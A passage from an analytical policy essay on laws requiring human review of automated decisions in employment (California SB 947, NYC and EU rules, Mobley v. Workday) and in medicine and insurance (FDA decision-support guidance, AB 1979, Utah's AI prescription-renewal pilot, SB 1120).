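National Law Review gives the example of software that reviews timecards and reports that an employee is often absent. A person checks her file and finds that she was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the report against her. The law should work this way, but two things could go wrong.

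SB 947 doesn't define "primarily". The employer could argue that the software only drew the manager's attention to the employee, and that the manager then based the decision on the attendance record. The employee could accept this and still argue that the manager would never have opened the record without the alert.

Suppose the software flags 30 of 2,000 employees and the manager fires 27 of them. The employer may have a good defence if "primarily" refers to the weight the manager gave the alert when she decided. But if it refers to what would have happened without the software, the employer relied on it heavily, because the other 1,970 employees were never at risk. The second reading fits the purpose of the law better, because an alert, like a ranking, can determine whom a manager considers.

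New York City's law on hiring and promotion tools has a more precise test. It covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. But employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet this test. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer that considers itself outside the definition has no reason to publish either.

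SB 947 addresses part of this problem by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The clause is carelessly drafted, because it first refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and only later to termination. "Deactivation" is left over from earlier drafts that covered platform workers. An employer might argue that the clause doesn't apply to dismissals, though the later reference to termination makes that argument unconvincing.

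A more serious weakness is that someone first has to find out that the employer used the system. The employer must send a notice only if it relied primarily on the software. If it denies having done so, the employee gets no notice and may never learn that there was an alert.

Corroboration could also fail. The reviewer could compare the alert with the timecards, see that the absences are real, and confirm it. The leave is recorded in the personnel file, which the statute allows the reviewer to use as evidence but doesn't require the reviewer to open. The employer is barred from using the "incomplete" report only if the reviewer notices that it is incomplete. The employee would still have rights under leave laws, and SB 947 separately prohibits using software to violate them, but to use these protections she would need to know why she had lost her job.

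*SB 947* (2026), a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a stricter earlier draft, with a duty to have a reviewer conduct an "independent investigation". Those words would have made it much harder to confirm an alert using only the data that produced it, but the final text dropped them. A cautious employer can still set this standard for itself. Opening the leave file takes a few minutes, and an employer that treats every alert as "primary" avoids having to argue about the word in court.

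### What changed after the SB 7 veto

SB 947 is a narrower version of SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025. The final text of SB 7, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), required human review of discipline, dismissal and deactivation decisions. It covered hiring mainly by requiring employers to tell applicants about the software. National Law Review describes SB 7 as prohibiting employers from relying primarily on AI for hiring and promotion, which goes further than the final text did.

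| | SB 7, vetoed | SB 947, signed |
|---|---|---|
| Workers covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Applicants | Notice that the employer uses an automated system for the position | Nothing |
| Current workers, before use | Notice covering decisions such as pay, evaluation and promotion | Nothing |
| Human review | Review of the output and of other relevant information, if any | Corroboration with the same data or other evidence |
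| Customer ratings | Not allowed as the only or main input | Allowed |
| Worker's data | Copy of the last 12 months | Description |

Newsom agreed that software could harm workers but objected to what he called "unfocused notification requirements" even for harmless tools. He also defended customer ratings as a way to reward good employees. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reports that he also vetoed the bill because California's forthcoming privacy rules already covered some of the same issues and he thought the state should first see how well they worked.

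Successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators made further cuts in 2026, removing workers' right to sue for damages, their right to a copy of their data, and the coverage of contractors. The last change most affects platform drivers, who may lose their income when a company closes their account but often don't count as employees.

Performance ratings are also largely outside SB 947. The Assembly committee describes delivery-van cameras that lowered drivers' ratings when other cars cut them off, and some drivers lost bonuses as a result. Unless losing a bonus counted as discipline, SB 947 would not require the employer to do anything. If the employer dismissed one of these drivers two years later because of her low ratings, it would be unclear whether the employer had relied primarily on the cameras or on a manager's evaluation.

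### Does it make sense to leave out hiring?

Dismissal usually harms a person more than one rejected application, because she loses an income she already has. But a wrong dismissal is easier to notice and correct. The earlier formula for the loss remaining after correction shows how these differences can offset each other. Suppose, again with invented values, that employees discover and correct 60% of wrong dismissals, applicants discover and correct 2% of wrong rejections, and each correction recovers half the loss.

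Dismissal: $50,000 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = $35,000

Rejection: $20,000 × (1 − 0.02 × 0.5) = $19,800

Correction recovers 30% of the loss from wrong dismissals but only 1% of the loss from wrongly rejecting job applicants. It was reasonable for California to begin with dismissals, because the average wrong dismissal still causes a larger loss after correction. If reversibility were the only consideration, though, the state should have begun with hiring.

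An employer may reject thousands of applicants for every employee it dismisses, which strengthens the argument for covering hiring. Simply adding up the applicants' losses would overstate the harm, because someone else gets each job and most rejected applicants would not have got it anyway. But an applicant can lose as much as a dismissed employee if the same software wrongly ranks them low at many employers.

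A rule for hiring can differ from the rule for dismissal. Corroborating every rejection would be expensive, but California could require employers to reread a random sample of rejected applications before they fill the post. Employers could also tell applicants which requirement the software marked as unmet. If an applicant learns that the software found no forklift licence on her résumé, she can send the licence while the vacancy is still open. She would have learned from SB 7's notice only that the employer used an automated system. That would not have revealed the error, but the notice would have cost almost nothing because the employer could have put it in an automatic reply or the job posting.

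Two other sets of California rules fill part of this gap, but neither requires a person to corroborate a rejection. The state's privacy rules will entitle some applicants to a notice and an explanation. Its anti-discrimination regulations, which have applied to automated hiring tools since October 2025, require employers to keep the relevant records for four years.

### The employers' and unions' arguments

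Employers object mainly to volume and cost. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2025) argued that SB 7 would apply even to simple scheduling software and produce so many notices that workers would stop finding them useful. It said data requests would take dozens of hours of staff time. It also said that if software caught an IT contractor interfering with customer accounts, the company could not remove the contractor until it had investigated.

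The objection about notices was a good one, and SB 947 does not require notice before use. The Chamber had suggested limiting notices to serious decisions, such as dismissal, made with little or no human involvement, which is close to what California eventually passed. Corroboration also seems unlikely to take much time. If an employer disciplines or dismisses 100 people a year because of software and each check takes two hours, the checks take 200 hours a year. That is a fifth of the time calculated earlier for reviewing 10,000 job applications, so the argument about volume is much stronger for hiring than for dismissal.

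The contractor example raises a real problem, because some conduct requires an immediate response. A short suspension on full pay would give someone time to check the evidence. But SB 947 doesn't define a "disciplinary" decision, so it would help if California clarified that such a suspension is not one.

Employers also argue that restrictions discourage the development of tools that could reduce bias. Human screening is biased. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies and found that applicants with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to be contacted. But software can also be biased. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that had learned from mostly male résumés and excluded women, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.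 Bias in human screening is a good reason to compare the software with the people it would replace, but it doesn't justify letting an employer dismiss someone without checking the facts.

The unions' argument starts from how widely managers already use these tools. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* reports an OECD survey in which 90% of the American managers polled had at least one tool of this kind, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan. In their submission to the committee, the unions and their allies cite a ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those, which would be about 12% of all the managers surveyed, let it make final decisions without human input. ResumeBuilder sells help with résumés, so the figure is a rough indication at best, but it still suggests that a ban on relying solely on software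 would affect some existing practices.

The unions also argue that software errors can do serious harm before anyone challenges them, and the case of the delivery van cameras supports this. A manager could have seen from the footage that another driver was at fault.

A union can waive SB 947's protections through a collective agreement that does so explicitly, sets out pay and working conditions, and provides its own protection from algorithmic management. A strong union could use the waiver to obtain better terms, such as a hearing before any dismissal. But the statute doesn't specify how much protection the agreement must provide, so a weak union might accept less than the law offers.

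### Rules in the EU and elsewhere in the US

The EU's AI Act covers much more of working life than SB 947. Its employment category includes systems used to target job advertisements, filter applications, evaluate candidates, decide promotions and dismissals, and monitor performance. Providers can avoid the high-risk duties if their software does only a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people, so a tool that scores applicants will normally be covered. From 2 December 2027, employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system. They will also have to tell applicants about it, and anyone seriously harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

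The EU's Platform Work Directive gives stronger protections to the workers California left out. It requires a human to decide whether to suspend or close an account, and it entitles the worker to written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must answer within two weeks. It must correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation. The directive therefore follows the distinction between undoing a harm and paying for it more closely than SB 947 does. A driver's rights in practice will depend on how each member state puts the directive into national law, which is due by 2 December 2026.

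New York City has enforced its law on hiring and promotion tools since July 2023. An independent auditor must test each covered tool for bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using it. The auditor compares how often different groups are selected. For example, if a tool advances 30% of men and 21% of women:

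impact ratio = 21% ÷ 30% = 0.7

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. It can show that a tool disadvantages a group, but not that the tool scored a particular person's résumé wrongly. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors reported at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies. The city had already checked the same companies and found one.

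Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, even unintentionally, in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. Employers must also give notice that they use AI, but the law doesn't require human review. Colorado went further in a 2024 law that gave rejected applicants reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal to a person where technically feasible. In 2025 Colorado postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. National Law Review lists Colorado, Connecticut and Texas among the states that now restrict automated employment decisions.

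Two companion laws in California take effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. AB 1883 bans workplace surveillance tools that use AI to infer people's emotions, with an exception for safety. SB 951 requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation is a substantial cause of a mass layoff, but not whether software chose which employees to lay off.

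### Whether applicants can sue the provider

A rejected applicant who suspects a fault in the screening software may have little reason to sue one employer, which may have used the software for only a few of her applications and may not know how it works. *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether applicants can sue the software's provider instead. US discrimination laws cover employers and their agents. In 2024 the court rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, but allowed him to argue that it acted as the employers' agent because they had delegated part of their screening to it.

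The court later allowed people to join the age discrimination claim against Workday if they were 40 or older and had applied through its platform since 24 September 2020, according to Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), an announcement by the plaintiffs' lawyers. More than 15,000 people joined. The court also allowed the applicants to claim disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages older people even if nobody intended it. Morse's *Workday Can't Get Quick Appeal In AI Bias Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the court refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately.

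In June 2026 the court let claims under California's discrimination law proceed even for applicants who lived and applied for jobs outside the state. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed, trained and operated the tools from its California headquarters. If this theory succeeds at trial, the law could protect applicants across the country from tools run in California. So far the court has decided only that the allegations are sufficient for the claims to continue.

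Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions". According to Bot Mutiny, it asked the court on 10 November 2026 to break up the group of 15,000, arguing that there was no evidence its AI had scored them. Members of the group must have been scored, sorted, ranked or screened by the disputed tools, which an applicant can't know without the employer's or Workday's records. SB 7's notice would have helped by telling applicants to Californian employers whether an automated system was in use for the position.

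The best argument for making providers liable is that they can fix a fault once for every employer, though employers choose the settings and may ignore the scores, which is the best argument against it. It would make sense to divide responsibility between them. If software systematically undervalues older applicants' experience, the provider is best placed to find and correct this. An employer that decides to read only the files rated "strong" should answer for the applicants it never considered. The court has not yet ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

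### Ratings that nobody could check

Human review also fails if the reviewer cannot check a score, as happened in Houston's public schools. The school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS that estimated each teacher's effect on students' test results. A low score could contribute to a teacher losing their job. SAS kept the method secret, and the district did not verify the scores.

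The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) a federal court allowed the central claim to go to trial. The judge found that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. Even the union's expert, who had seen more of the underlying code than a teacher could, could not reproduce them. The US Constitution entitles public employees with a protected interest in their job to due process, so the district could not simply ask teachers to trust the result. The court dismissed other claims, including the argument that using the scores at all was irrational.

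The scores were also hard to correct. The system compared teachers with one another, so changing one teacher's data could change the others' results. The district had told teachers that correcting a score would require it to pay for a new analysis of everyone. A small mistake in one teacher's data could remain in her record because correcting it was too expensive. Any employer that rates employees against their colleagues may have a similar problem and should test how it would correct one rating before using the ratings to dismiss people.

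The district settled later in 2017, before a final judgment, and agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers while the scores remained unverifiable. The constitutional argument doesn't apply to private employers. SB 947 would let a Houston teacher ask for a description of her own data, which might show that the system had credited her with the wrong students, but it would not let her check the calculation. However, a reviewer who admitted being unable to corroborate the score would have to stop the district from relying on it.

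### From search to dismissal

The table below compares the duties in SB 947 with those in EU law. It leaves out California's privacy rules and the GDPR's right to human intervention, which may also apply. "Overseer" means the competent person whom employers must assign under the AI Act from 2 December 2027. That person doesn't have to make each decision.

| Stage | What is at stake | How an error can be undone | What SB 947 asks of a person | What EU law asks of a person |
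|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and advertising | Hearing about the job | Advertise more widely before the vacancy closes | Nothing | Overseer |
| Screening and ranking | An interview | Reread the file before interviews end; seldom possible later | Nothing | Overseer |
| Final selection | The job | Change the choice before someone accepts; afterwards usually money | Nothing | Overseer |
| Performance rating | Pay, reputation and later decisions | Correct the rating and everything based on it | Nothing, unless the rating is itself a disciplinary decision | Overseer |
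| Promotion | Higher pay and a better post | Back pay or the next vacancy | Nothing | Overseer |
| Discipline | Pay and a clean record | Withdraw the warning and repay lost wages | Corroborate the decision if the employer relied primarily on software | Overseer; for platform workers, a human must decide on a suspension |
| Dismissal | Income, insurance and sometimes the right to stay in the country | Reinstatement while the post exists; otherwise usually money | Corroborate the decision if the employer relied primarily on software | Overseer; for platform workers, a human must decide |

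## Limits in medicine and health insurance

In medicine, the harm from a wrong AI output depends on who acts on it. If the system advises a doctor, she may catch the error before it reaches the patient. If the system issues a diagnosis or prescription without her, the pharmacist or the patient has to catch the error. If an insurer uses the system to decide whether to pay, the patient may go without treatment even when the doctor's plan is right.

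### Advice that a doctor can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted certain software that advises health professionals, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued three weeks earlier, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

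Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single test result, and it must support a professional rather than a patient. Finally, the professional must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. According to National Law Review, this means explaining the software's data, methods, testing and limits in plain language, and showing the facts about the individual patient.

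When a program recommends a lower dose of a blood thinner, the doctor can check the advice in a minute if the program shows the patient's latest kidney result and the guideline it applied. If it shows only the new dose and a confidence of 94%, she can accept or reject the advice but can't review it.

If software fails the test, the FDA regulates it as a device rather than banning it, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The maker may then need to show the agency evidence that the software works. This arrangement is sensible because a regulator's checks matter more when doctors can't do their own.

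Before the 2026 guidance, exempt software had to offer a list of options. The FDA will no longer enforce its device rules against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation and meets the other criteria, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. This avoids lists padded with bad options, but it also removes the need to choose, so a doctor can accept the software's answer without thinking about alternatives.

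Time pressure still counts against an exemption. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA now considers time pressure under the independent-review criterion, because a doctor may be unable to review the basis for an urgent decision. According to National Law Review, the agency also considers how automated the software is. The FDA has not defined "time-critical", so the maker of a program that warns of worsening infections can't easily tell whether the exemption applies.

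The main weakness of the test is that it depends only on what the software allows a doctor to do. If a hospital sends her 40 recommendations an hour, she has 90 seconds for each, and the software remains exempt even if she reads none of the explanations. In the trials described earlier, flawed advice misled doctors who were free to reject it.

### California's AB 1979

California's AB 1979 puts duties on health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use the software. It became law on 30 September 2026, the same day as SB 947, and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*.

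CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) describes the statute's two main rules. These organisations must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability" to exercise independent judgement whenever software informs a patient's care. They may not use AI to independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Record-keeping and messages that involve no professional judgement are exempt.

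An April draft of the first rule, described in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), was stronger. It prohibited clinical decisions based solely on the software's output and required a professional to exercise independent judgement when approving them. By July, the professional only had to retain the ability to exercise that judgement, according to a later analysis by the board, which took a neutral position. A doctor who approved 50 dose changes without reading them would still meet that requirement.

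The weaker wording can reasonably be defended because a hospital can't observe whether a doctor thought independently, but it can control whether she has the time, information and permission to disagree. The rule could be useful if "reasonable steps" comes to mean providing these things, but it will achieve little if the phrase comes to mean adding a line to the staff handbook.

CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026) shows that Governor Newsom vetoed a companion bill that would have protected workers who exercise their own judgement. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the bill would also have stopped the software's developer or deployer from escaping liability by blaming a professional for failing to override the software. That clause directly addressed Elish's concern that the nearest person absorbs the blame. Without it, a hospital can still try this defence in court.

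### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has allowed what AB 1979's second rule prohibits. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive some rules while a company tests a product, and it did so for Doctronic, a New York company whose AI renews prescriptions. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

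A patient proves her identity and uploads a photograph of the bottle or label. The software reads the drug and dose, then checks them against Surescripts, a national prescription database. It asks why she takes the drug and whether it works, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. If a renewal fits the clinical guidelines, the software authorises a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

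Complex or contradictory cases go to a doctor licensed in Utah. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI, and both they and patients can ask for a doctor. But if the software can't read the label or match the name, it gives the patient a technical support address. Someone with a faded label may therefore go without a renewal even though no clinician has considered the request.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, asthma and depression. It excludes controlled substances such as opioids. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), issued in May, says the list also excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. This last exclusion does not cover every drug for which laboratory tests are relevant. The memorandum says kidney tests are relevant to metformin,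 a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes a blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, which is also on it.

Doctors' involvement falls in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

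Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the agreement requires checks for only 250 patients in total. If each patient renewed one drug, that would be an average of 1.3 patients per drug on the list. Most would probably take the common drugs, so the doctors might never see a renewal for a rarer, more dangerous one.

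Even a perfect result in 250 cases would leave considerable uncertainty. When reviewers find no serious errors in n independent cases, the highest error rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is roughly

upper limit = 3 ÷ n

This gives 1.2% after 250 cases and 0.24% after 1,250. If the system then renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year, a rate of 0.24% would mean 240 serious errors annually. The true number could be far lower, but the first two phases can't establish that.

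### What the first results show

The state published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises them as percentages. The equivalent numbers per 1,000 requests are below.

| AI's recommendation | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65, because the doctor wanted more information |
| Send to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87, because the AI was too cautious |

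The 65 cases matter most because in phase three those renewals would go to the pharmacy without a doctor seeing them first. The renewals were not necessarily mistakes, since a doctor who asks for a recent blood test may find that the result is normal. Slides from the State of Utah describe the risk in the disagreements as generally mild. They also report that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other, so the 91% agreement rate doesn't show that the software is worse than a doctor.

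It doesn't show that the software is safe either. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. They also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a symptom, they wouldn't know and might agree with a bad renewal. A better test would have doctors interview a random sample of patients before seeing the AI's summary. The state has started an independent evaluation.

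### Objections to the pilot

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because doctors still reviewed every prescription renewal. That was a good reason to continue the pilot in April, but it did not justify the plan to remove those doctors. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report, the company expected in July to fully automate renewals soon, and none of the five AI specialists overseeing the pilot was a doctor.

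The American College of Physicians argues that a renewal request may be a chance to spot a worsening condition. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or rash. Doctronic's software asks about symptoms, so it may catch these. If it has no access to test results, it is much less likely to catch a problem the patient can't feel, such as declining kidney function.

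The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepts much of this criticism. Its memorandum says that a record of past prescriptions lacks laboratory results, blood pressure trends and hospital notes, and that this information is most useful in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. The office still recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or take a free video appointment. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a requirement could exclude many of them.

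The office also argues that ordinary renewals often get little attention. Doctors work through queues of requests, and pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. This comparison is fair for one refill but weaker for a patient who renews every 90 days, because the chance that her health has changed grows with each renewal.

Refusing or delaying a renewal can also harm patients. The memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Only some of them had trouble getting a renewal, so the figure overstates what the pilot could prevent. Still, a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting weeks for an appointment is worse off than one who gets them in minutes for $4.

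Requiring human review only when software refuses treatment would not be enough in medicine. An insurer can let software approve physiotherapy because a wrong approval mostly costs money. But if software renews a blood thinner for someone who has started bleeding internally, the drug may injure her, and a doctor who reviews the renewal a week later may be too late to prevent it.

In response, the May memorandum sets different rules for different drugs. It removes flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. Before each renewal of certain blood thinners, the software must ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned operations, and the case goes to a doctor if the patient answers yes to any of these. Patients on these drugs also need current laboratory results and a visit to a doctor at about 90 days. These changes are better than a uniform review phase because they involve a doctor where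 an error would be hardest to undo.

### Who is liable for a wrong renewal

Utah's waiver covers enforcement by the state's licensing division and leaves injured patients their usual legal remedies. But Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was higher. At $4 per renewal, the cap would normally be $200. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy told the company to remove the malpractice clause and not to apply the cap to renewals. The state's slides list updated terms among later improvements, and Becker's Hospital Review reports that the company has malpractice insurance.

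The agreement also allows a doctor to be the named prescriber without dealing with the patient, and protects her from professional discipline for doing so. It would be unfair to punish a doctor for a decision she didn't make, but her name on the prescription suggests that she made it. Naming the company on the prescription, with a doctor who answers for the system's clinical rules, would show patients more accurately whom to hold responsible.

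### New pilots and the question of scope

The head of the American Medical Association warned of a "slippery slope" from prescription renewals to other medical decisions, according to Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026). Reason also mentions Utah's agreement with Legion Health, whose AI processes refills of some mental health drugs. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the state let Nolla Health use AI to issue initial acne prescriptions. Doctors check prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 weekly, then check at least 10% each month.

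This partly confirms the warning, but a first prescription isn't always riskier than a renewal. Nolla's pilot covers eight creams and gels whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A wrong prescription for one of these is easier to notice and undo than a wrong renewal of a heart drug, because a patient can stop using a cream that irritates her skin.

The state also appears to have learned from the dispute, since a doctor chosen by the licensing board will oversee the review of Nolla's prescriptions. FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that another company, August AI, will renew prescriptions from a list of about 148 drugs, starting with the lower-risk ones. August AI's software also screens patients for suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare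 Pilots* (2026).

The federal position is less clear. Doctronic's software deals directly with patients, so it doesn't fit the exemption for software that advises professionals. Yet the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic treats its service as the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and its executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

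### Eye screening without a doctor

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for diabetic eye disease without requiring a doctor to interpret the images. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness, often without early symptoms. The system analyses photographs of both eyes in a primary care office, then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months.

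In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 patients and could fully analyse the results of 819. The system detected 87.2% of cases of more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of the other patients. An independent centre had made the reference diagnoses from more detailed images.

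Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. At these rates, the software would refer 87 of them and miss 13, and would also refer about 84 of the 900 healthy patients. The specialist would correct the false referrals at the next appointment, after some lost time and worry. The 13 missed patients would usually have another chance of detection after a year, but some could lose sight in the meantime, so the process is only partly reversible.

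| | Eye screening | Doctronic's renewals |
|---|---|---|
| What the software needs to know | What the photographs show | The patient's current health, medicines and test results |
| How researchers or reviewers judged it | Against an independent centre's grading | Against the opinions of the company's doctors |
| Effect of too much caution | An unnecessary specialist appointment | An unnecessary contact with a doctor |
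| Effect of a missed problem | Disease may progress until the next screening | The patient may take an unsuitable drug for up to 90 days |
| Evidence before use without a doctor | Clinical trial and FDA authorisation | Review of 250 patients' renewals |

The eye system is easier to check because its task is narrow and the photograph contains most of the information needed. A specialist can also examine the same photograph years later, but if Doctronic's software omits a question about a symptom, no reviewer can reconstruct the answer.

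Screening in the primary care office also reaches people who would otherwise go unscreened. In a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, Wolf and colleagues (2024) found that everyone offered the AI examination completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. A system that misses 13% of cases may therefore find more disease than a more accurate examination that most patients don't attend. The trial is too small to show how much vision loss this prevents.

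AB 1979 could complicate such screening in California. If it reserves this diagnosis for a licensed professional, a clinic can't let the software make it alone. The clinic might argue that the software only screens and that a doctor ordered the test. The statute doesn't mention eye screening, so a licensing board or court may have to decide.

### Who may refuse to pay for care

When insurers use software to help decide about payment, refusals need the most attention. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another professional competent in the clinical issue may make that judgement. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Software may not rely only on data about groups of patients.

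Because SB 1120 covers delays as well as refusals, insurers can't avoid it by leaving requests unanswered. The duty to consider the patient's circumstances also makes it hard to defend signing refusals in batches, as Cigna's doctors did with PxDx. But the law sets no minimum time for review and doesn't stop the doctor from seeing the software's recommendation first.

A 2025 Texas law bars the use of software to make a refusal "wholly or partly", but still allows its use for administrative work. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to personally review each refusal based on medical necessity, without relying solely on someone else's recommendation. The Arizona rule is easier to apply because it describes what the doctor must do. In Texas, an insurer and a patient could disagree about whether software "partly" made a refusal that a doctor approved.

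Insurers can object that doctors are expensive and reviews take time. A rough calculation suggests that the cost is manageable. If a doctor spent ten minutes on each of the 3.2 million refusals that Medicare Advantage plans issued in 2023:

3.2 million × 10 minutes ≈ 533,000 hours ≈ 267 doctors working 2,000 hours a year

That is a small number for plans covering more than 30 million people. Complex cases would take longer, but insurers could still use software to approve simple requests immediately.

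State laws also leave out many patients because they generally don't govern Medicare Advantage plans or self-funded plans, in which employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves. Most Americans with coverage through an employer are in self-funded plans. Federal rules already require a suitable professional to review a Medicare Advantage plan's refusal on medical grounds. In 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, also told plans that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending a patient's care.

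### Late treatment and late payment

How much harm a wrong refusal does depends heavily on when the insurer makes it.

| Time of refusal | Immediate effect | What a later reversal restores |
|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | The patient waits, pays or goes without | Treatment from then on, but not the time lost |
| During treatment | The patient leaves or starts paying | The money if she stayed; little of the lost recovery if she left |
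| After treatment | The patient or hospital waits for payment | Most of the loss, if they could afford to wait |

Two wrongful refusals involving the same sum and the same delay can need very different levels of review, depending on whether the patient has already been treated. Suppose the rehabilitation described earlier costs $10,000 and the insurer corrects its error after 60 days. If the patient has already had the treatment and the hospital can wait for payment, the delay costs about $82 in interest at 5% a year. If she is still waiting to start, a late approval can't give back the weeks when rehabilitation would have helped most.

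Late payment can still cause harm. A patient with an unpaid hospital bill may put off her next appointment, and a doctor who often waits for payment may stop offering the treatment. Some of the harm then falls on later patients, who don't appear in any record of refusals.

### Medicare's WISeR model

CMS used this difference in timing to design the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a new programme that began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It applies to original Medicare, the government-run alternative to Medicare Advantage. Original Medicare had seldom required approval in advance. Under the model, technology companies use AI and clinicians to review selected services that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis.

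The model excludes emergency services, services that Medicare covers only for hospital inpatients, and services that can't be significantly delayed without substantial risk to patients. Doctors can request approval first, or they can provide the treatment and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. If they treat first, the patient gets treatment on time and a wrong refusal mainly delays payment. But the doctor takes a financial risk and may prefer to wait for the company's approval. For a patient in severe pain, even a delay that CMS considers safe can be a serious loss.

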